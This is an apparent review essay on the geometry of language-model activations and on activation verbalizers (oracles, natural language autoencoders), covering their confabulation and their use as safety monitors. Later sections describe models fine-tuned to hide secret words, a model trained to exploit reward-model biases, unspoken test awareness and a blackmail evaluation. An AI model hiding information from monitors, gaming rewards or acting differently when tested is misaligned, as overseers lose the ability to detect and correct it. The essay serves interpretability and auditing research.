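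Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, a bit like a corkscrew, and six principal components accounted for 95% of their variance. A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. A probe can do this even when the activations follow a twisting curve, because the curve can advance steadily along one direction.

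The twist matters when the model compares the count with the line width, which it represents on a second curve at the newline tokens. An attention head computes a query from the current position and a key from the newline. The matrices that compute them rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. This raises the cosine similarity between matching vectors from at most about 0.25 in the residual stream to nearly 1. The dot product of query and key is therefore large when the line is nearly full, whatever its width, and the head attends to the newline.

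This wouldn't work if count and width each lay on a single axis. A linear operation could then only stretch or shift them, and their product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. A single axis would also need very long vectors or very small gaps between counts to fit all 150.

A single attention head's output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters left on the line, so it takes several heads with different offsets to tell the two apart. Late in the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91.

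Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by editing the model's activations. Deleting the six dimensions that contain the count curve strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. In the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for a different count. This changed whether the model predicted a newline, even when they limited the edit to the six dimensions.

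The researchers also used the mechanism to disrupt the model's newline prediction. Some of the counting heads treat two at signs (@@) as a starting point, because these signs mark positions in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted them into the "aluminum" prompt, where they were irrelevant, the heads attended to them as well as to the newline, and the model predicted the next newline less well. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and those that disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code.

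I find these interventions much more convincing than the picture of the curve, because they changed the model's output as the mechanism predicts. But models practise breaking lines constantly in training, and other quantities may not be represented so tidily. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) looked for similar curves in three open-weight models. For the size of numbers in a text, the averages needed four or five components and showed no clear order, although probes explained 54% to 69% of the variance on new examples.

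For the nesting depth of brackets, one component explained more than 90% of the variance. Bassi and Tomar interpret this as a one-dimensional curve. But in Gemma 2 2B, depth 0 had its own direction, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. A single outlier such as depth 0 can produce a dominant component even when there is no curve.

### Probability estimates along a curve

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to an internal state, which is what a model expects to come next. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, for example one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that bell curve. The researchers call these probabilities a belief.

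The activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve when the standard deviation was held at 100, and those for different standard deviations lay along another curve when the mean was held at 500. When the researchers changed the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

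The curvature for the mean is a fact about this model and not a mathematical necessity. For a bell curve with mean μ and SD σ, the log-probability of a number x is

ln p(x) = μx/σ² − x²/(2σ²) + c

where c doesn't depend on x and so doesn't affect how the numbers compare. With σ fixed, only the first term matters, and it grows in proportion to μ. A model could therefore represent the mean along a straight line, and moving halfway along it would give the halfway mean with the same spread.

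Sarfati and colleagues moved Llama's activations for a mean of 300 in a straight line towards the average activation for a mean of 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the spread was far too wide. When they instead followed a curve through the average activations for intermediate means, the spread stayed much closer to 100. A researcher who looked only at the mean would have judged the straight-line steering a success.

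Probes also had a limited range. One trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from 350 got worse at distinguishing neighbouring means the further they were from those values. Similarly, if mood lies on a curve, a probe trained on very sad and very happy replies might be unreliable for mild moods.

The researchers could estimate the probe direction for a mean of 350, which they had left out of the fit, from the directions for 300 and 400. But when they added the separate curves for the mean and the SD, the result did not match the activations for new combinations of the two.

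### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering along a curve with steering along a straight line for days, months, letters and ages. They replaced the activation at layer 28 with each of 50 points between one average activation and another, and recorded the model's probabilities for the possible answers. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens received more probability than any single answer.

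The researchers also fitted a curve to the model's normal output probabilities. For weekdays, these probabilities also form a loop, because a model that answers "Friday" gives some of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday. The table shows how well distances between activations match distances along this output curve, and how far steering pushed the outputs away from it.

| Variable | Correlation, distance along the activation curve | Correlation, straight-line distance | Deviation, steering along the curve | Deviation, straight-line steering |
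|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, straight-line steering took the outputs about 2.8 times as far from normal as steering along the curve did. Part of the curve's advantage is built into the test. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we would expect the model to give those answers on the way. Layer 28 is also close to the end of a 32-layer network, where the activation has to contain the coming answer.

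The reverse experiment avoids part of this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues specified a smooth sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to stay on the fitted curve. The activations they found were closer to the curve than a straight path was. For days, the fit (R²) was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight path, and for ages it was 0.47, compared with 0.24. The fit for ages is weak enough that paths away from the curve could still produce normal outputs.

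A shape can also arise from the prompt alone. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model a list of the words visited on a long random walk across the grid. The average activations for the squares formed a curved sheet. Steering along one direction of the sheet moved the model's predictions mostly horizontally across the grid, and steering along the other moved them up or down.

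These results suggest that strong steering can garble text because it pushes activations into regions that the later layers never learned to handle. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes this in its model, where capability falls as activations move further off the manifold. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) instead describes activations as sitting in separate basins, with later layers correcting small disturbances. On this account, steering works when it moves an activation into another basin. The sudden jumps between weekdays would also fit this account. A gradual change in a predicted mean seems to fit a continuous curve better, though many small basins might produce a similar pattern.

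### Curves that come from the method

PCA can produce curves from data that contain nothing more than a smooth order. Suppose a variable has four values, and each step from one to the next moves the activation by one unit in an entirely new direction:

(0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1)

The only pattern in the activations is that neighbouring values have similar ones. The four points still form an arch on the first two principal components, at about (−0.85, 0.35), (−0.35, −0.35), (0.35, −0.35) and (0.85, 0.35). With more values, the later components show waves with more and more peaks.

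In 2023 the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn showed that PCA can find such waves in smooth data even when nothing in the data oscillates. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, warns that patterns that look simple and intuitive can mislead, because PCA optimises particular statistical features of the data.

The counting curve has ripples of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced them by simulating 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracts its neighbours and repels all others. We should therefore expect ripples whenever a model packs many ordered values into a few dimensions, and they aren't evidence of anything specific to counting. The loop of weekdays is harder to explain as an artefact, because smoothness alone wouldn't put Sunday next to Monday.

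Shuffling the labels is too weak a control for this problem because it destroys the smoothness along with any real shape. A better control would be random data in which similarity falls off with distance at the same rate. If those data produce the same arch, the arch shows only that similar values have similar activations.

A curve through averages may also not pass near any individual activation. If half the activations for Wednesday were far to one side of the curve and half were far to the other, their average could fall on the curve even though none of them were close to it. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge this limitation in their own results. They also swapped the parts of activations along the first three components, which greatly reduced the accuracy of probes, but they did not test whether the model's behaviour changed.

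### Finding a shape that nobody chose

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which variable they were looking for. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first. They trained probes for a single direction and did not know to treat the character count and the line width as separate quantities. They found the right variables with the help of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which had learned its features without labels. Ten of its features responded to different ranges of the character count and together reproduced the curve closely.

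Sparse autoencoders usually split a shape across many features. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types on Llama 3.1 8B and examined variables such as years, temperatures and colours. For years, many features responded only to a certain decade or to years with the same last digit. Reconstructing a shape took many more features than the number of dimensions it occupied. The features together contained the information about the shape, but a researcher who looked at them one at a time would not see the curve.

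Bhalla and colleagues looked for shapes without labels by grouping features that tended to be active together or to exclude one another. Grouping features that point in similar directions did not work, because features for different parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Their method recovered the known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific texts. But they call it a workaround, because many features respond to several things at once and blur the groups.

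Other label-free methods also have limits. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the activation manifold from data, but it evaluates steering with the same kind of output curve that Wurgaft and colleagues used, and that kind of curve requires knowing the answers. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) used HDBSCAN to find curved regions in nine models, but the regions covered a median of only 45% of tokens. A language model labelled the regions in two of the models and judged that the input alone best explained 93% of them in one and 96% in the other, so the method looks unpromising for finding a model's own states.

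### Moods and preferences

None of these studies fitted a curve to a model's moods or preferences and tested it. The closest cases are political bias and scientific uncertainty in the study by Bhalla and colleagues. The uncertainty shape follows how imprecise a measurement is, so it may represent what a text reports about an experiment rather than how sure the model is of its own answer.

Mabrok suggests, only as an illustration, that emotional content might have one coordinate for pleasantness and another for excitement. Hollowell found two such axes in Gemma's emotion vectors, but correlations with human ratings can't show whether the emotions lie on a flat plane or a curved surface.

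Straight directions may be good enough for many purposes. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (*How to Track Your Tangent Space*, 2026) split the activations of three models into a part that behaves like a sum of straight directions and a curved remainder. Most of the interpretable content was in the straight part, with exceptions in tasks already known to have curved geometry. However, they measured interpretable content with a linear map from activations to tokens, which may favour the straight part. They also found that estimating the local shape from neighbouring activations gave noisy results, even in a tiny network whose true shape they knew.

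To study gloom, a researcher could collect replies of similar length about the same frost-killed tomatoes, written at ten levels of gloominess. They could fit a curve to the average activations for eight of the levels and test it on the other two. They could then steer the model along the curve and along the straight line between its ends, and compare how each affects the model's later choices. If the halfway point on the straight line produced odd text where the curve produced a mildly gloomy reply, the usual sad-to-happy direction would be a poor guide to intermediate moods. But the curve might reflect only the mood of the text, as might probes trained on acted moods.

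## Does translating activations into text avoid the problem?

A person has to decide what the results from probes, clusters and fitted curves represent. An activation verbalizer automates that step. It is a second network, usually a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, that takes the model's activations as input and writes about them in ordinary language. In the tomato conversation, software could copy the activation at the final full stop of the bleak reply and pass it to the verbalizer, which might write about ruined crops and a discouraging tone. Nobody adds a question to the conversation, so the measurement causes no reactivity.

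The description still comes from a language model. When people and models report on themselves, they leave things out, infer answers from visible clues and make up plausible details. A verbalizer could make the same mistakes when describing another network's activations.

### Asking a second network

Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles in 2025. An oracle receives activations and a question about them, such as what language the text is in, and generates an answer. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the formula for the input. The question comes with a placeholder token, and after the oracle's second layer the residual-stream vector r at that token becomes

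r + |r| · h/|h|

where h is the activation from the model under study. The added vector always has the same length as r, so the oracle receives the direction of h but not its length.

The training questions all have known answers. Some are about a hidden instruction the model was following, and others require a yes-or-no classification. The oracle also learns to predict the tokens that come before or after the activation. To answer any question about gloom, it would have to generalize from this training.

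The question can't affect the model under study, but it can affect the oracle's answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording the question shifted the oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, the oracle invented a reason involving memorable brand names.

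Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle's accuracy was 50%, but the difference between its "Yes" and "No" logits had an AUC of 0.83. Villuri and colleagues found the same kind of miscalibration in a model's ordinary answers. Asking the oracle repeatedly can expose some guesses. When the oracle had to name a secret word, 46.6% of single answers were correct. Among answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer.

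### Text that has to rebuild the activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed instruction in which the activation h takes the place of one token's table entry, and it writes a short text. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that text and outputs a vector ĥ. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average of

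|h − ĥ|²

with activations scaled to length one. The researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error of the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the text preserves enough information to explain 70% of the variance. The finished NLAs for three Claude models explained 60% to 80%.

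This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read snippets of text and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. A penalty then kept the verbalizer's writing close to this starting point. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries were guesses about a model's internal processing, and those guesses shaped how the verbalizer words its descriptions of real activations.

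The descriptions can still reveal something the model has not yet written. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's descriptions mentioned a rabbit, and the model then used "rabbit" as its rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. This steering worked about half the time, and when it did, the new line usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

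Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for not just asking the model a follow-up question. The question lets the model combine clues that it had not combined while writing, and this method relies on the model to answer honestly. They speculate that the verbalizer has less opportunity to draw new conclusions because it receives one activation instead of the whole conversation, but they concede that it could still infer more than the activation encodes.

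### Could the verbalizer be reading the prompt?

An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it. A verbalizer could recover that text, which researchers call text inversion, and then answer from it as any reader of the text could. Even an accurate description produced this way gives no privileged access to the model.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that predate NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that has had no special training, while latent interpretation tuning trains the verbalizer on questions and answers about activations. The benchmark questions were about facts related to something named in the prompt, such as a country's currency. The researchers compared both methods with an ordinary model that received the prompt and the question but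 no activations.

| Model | Text only | Tuned verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral 8B | 68% | 61% | 27% |

They also trained a separate network to reconstruct the prompt from Llama's activations, then gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy named the right currency 82% of the time, compared with 79% for the tuned verbalizer, and the right sport for an athlete 76% of the time, compared with 84%. In another experiment, the verbalizer had information that the model under study lacked, and its answers came from that information.

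These results show that the benchmark can't establish whether a verbalizer reports anything beyond the text, but verbalizers may still do so. A more direct test keeps the text the same and changes the activations. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, using the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open-weight models. They fine-tuned three copies of each model to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it, then applied the original verbalizers without further training.

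Across the twelve fine-tuned models, the descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Some of those positions came after replies that differed between copies of a model, so the fairest comparison uses only the text that all three copies shared. In that text, the descriptions named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. None of the prompts contained any of the words, and text inversion can't explain why the descriptions named different words for different copies when the text was the same.

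In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at the same token of the same text. This should remove much of what both activations encode about the text. The verbalizer's descriptions of the difference included the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, and so before any question about a secret.

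A secret word is easy to detect, however, because the fine-tuning trained it into the weights and it may affect activations throughout a conversation. A passing mood could affect them much less.

It can also be hard to tell whether information comes from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score models during training. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of these biases. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the study, and they helped an automated auditor find the cause of the model's behaviour. The NLA's own training text included no documents about the study, but the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about the study. The descriptions are useful to an auditor in either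 case, but they don't establish whether a particular activation contained the information.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Even a verbalizer that uses the activation may describe it wrongly. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to recover an activation, not whether the text is true. For example, if the verbalizer mentions a particular Korean king whenever a passage concerns the records of his dynasty, the reconstructor can learn to turn his name into the right activation, even if the passage never mentions him.

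Denamganaï proves a general version of this point. If every description swapped the words "calm" and "afraid", and the reconstructor swapped them back before computing its vector, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but someone reading the descriptions would get the state backwards. So no reconstruction score can guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so little of the information can depend on exact wording. This doesn't rule out systematic errors of meaning, because a description with swapped meanings keeps them when translated into French. The initial training on Claude's summaries makes such swaps unlikely for common words, but it protects less against them in claims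 about a model's internal states, because Claude was guessing at those states. Denamganaï also describes an experiment in which an NLA that started out producing implausible claims reconstructed activations nearly as well as a standard one, although a judge found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

To test how much a reader can learn from the NLA's descriptions, Denamganaï wrote a true account of each of about 95 conversations and several false ones that changed one or two claims. Another language model ranked the accounts using only the description. The ranking model scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, where 0% is the result with shuffled descriptions and 100% is a perfect ranking. When given the transcript, it scored 92% to 100%. Methods that only had to match an account to the right conversation did much better than 12% for Qwen, scoring 58% to 74%.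 The score using answers from an activation oracle was also low, at 19%.

Facts in the transcript can be read without a verbalizer, so another of Denamganaï's tests matters more. The model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and a second run without the hint showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether it had. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a reader could learn little from them about its effect. This is good evidence that the information was lost when the NLA translated the activation into text.

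Interventions can check the descriptions without relying on reconstruction alone. In another experiment, a system prompt offered Claude a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered Claude with the resulting difference vector, which made odd answers more common. They conclude that the description had captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector may act like an added instruction, so the experiment shows that the state influences the choice but not that it is a belief. I think they are right about that, but the experiment does support calling it a functional state, which only has to influence what the model does.

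### Invented details

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of these descriptions the text supports. A language model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the text up to the token where the activation was read. For the four released NLAs, the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. Yet a judge that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

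One source text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was correctly about a person's real name, but it gave the wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. This is roughly what one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument.

The percentages overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. The main reason to use a verbalizer is to learn things that the text doesn't state, and this measure counts those things as unsupported. The NLA's description of Claude's plan to rhyme with "rabbit" would have counted as unsupported, because the word was not yet in the text.

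Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open-weight models, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. The studies may disagree because they used different models and judges, but neither found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

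Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's statements about a text's general theme were more often right than the names or quotations it gave, and that claims it repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They tested this only on claims about the input, because they had no answer key for the model's internal states. A repeated claim could still be false if the verbalizer makes the same mistake about similar activations.

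Lek and colleagues propose a different reward. The standard one compares h with a single reconstructed vector, so it can fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the description correctly states that it is horizontal. This rules out two of the four, but the remaining two still average to (0, 0), as all four did. The reconstructor's best single guess is therefore no better than before, and including the information doesn't increase the verbalizer's reward.

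Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy lies halfway between two possible activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the description "horizontal" identifies (1, 0) as the right one. In tests on three models, the descriptions became substantially more useful during training, as they did with the standard method, but confabulation increased less than with the standard method and there were fewer writing defects. However, the reward doesn't check claims against the text, so a false detail can still earn a reward if it helps remove the noise.

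### What a verbalizer fails to mention

Training can also teach a verbalizer to leave something out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide words such as "leaf" and trained activation oracles on the altered models. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models that hid other words named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model that hid the same word named it 35% of the time. The effect was smaller for models that had learned to refuse all requests for the hidden word.

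Probes could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar in self-reports, where a strong "yes" in the middle layers disappeared before the output. The oracles may have learned to ignore the word because it was present in every training activation and so never helped to distinguish one correct answer from another. Auditors may be better off keeping a verbalizer trained on the original model, which Torrielli and colleagues used successfully.

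A description that doesn't mention gloom is therefore weak evidence that the activation contains none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that some information may be in a form that a verbalizer can't put into words, though they call this concern speculative.

### Audits and production monitors

Anthropic has used NLAs mainly to suggest explanations that researchers then test by other means. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The researchers later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

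NLAs have also helped detect whether a model treats a situation as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to describe the activations at 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's transcripts, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts, and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of a test raised or lowered the rate, as expected.

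Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would change in much the same way. The steering result doesn't settle this, because a vector for "this is a test" could put the idea of a test into the description whether or not the model represented its own situation as a test. The rate is also a poor measure of how common such awareness is. In an evaluation that gives the model an incentive to commit blackmail, the NLA indicated awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's own written remarks did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long reply.

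The compute a verbalizer needs limits how much of a conversation it can cover. The verbalizers for Claude generate about 500 tokens per activation, whereas a linear probe needs little more than a dot product. Torrielli and colleagues found that a program could choose promising positions using only the structure of the chat, such as whether a token was in the user's message or the reply. On three of their four datasets, describing 5% of the positions achieved 95.8% of the success rate of describing all of them.

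Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that can help safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their output. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

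Anthropic's public announcement of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method more boldly, with the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who reads this will treat a description as testimony, or treat the lack of an incriminating description as proof of innocence. The risk depends on how people use the output. If they use it to select transcripts for investigation, many invented details are acceptable, because someone will check the transcripts by other means. A welfare assessment that quoted a verbalizer's description of despair would have no such check unless researchers also tested whether the state affected the model's later choices.
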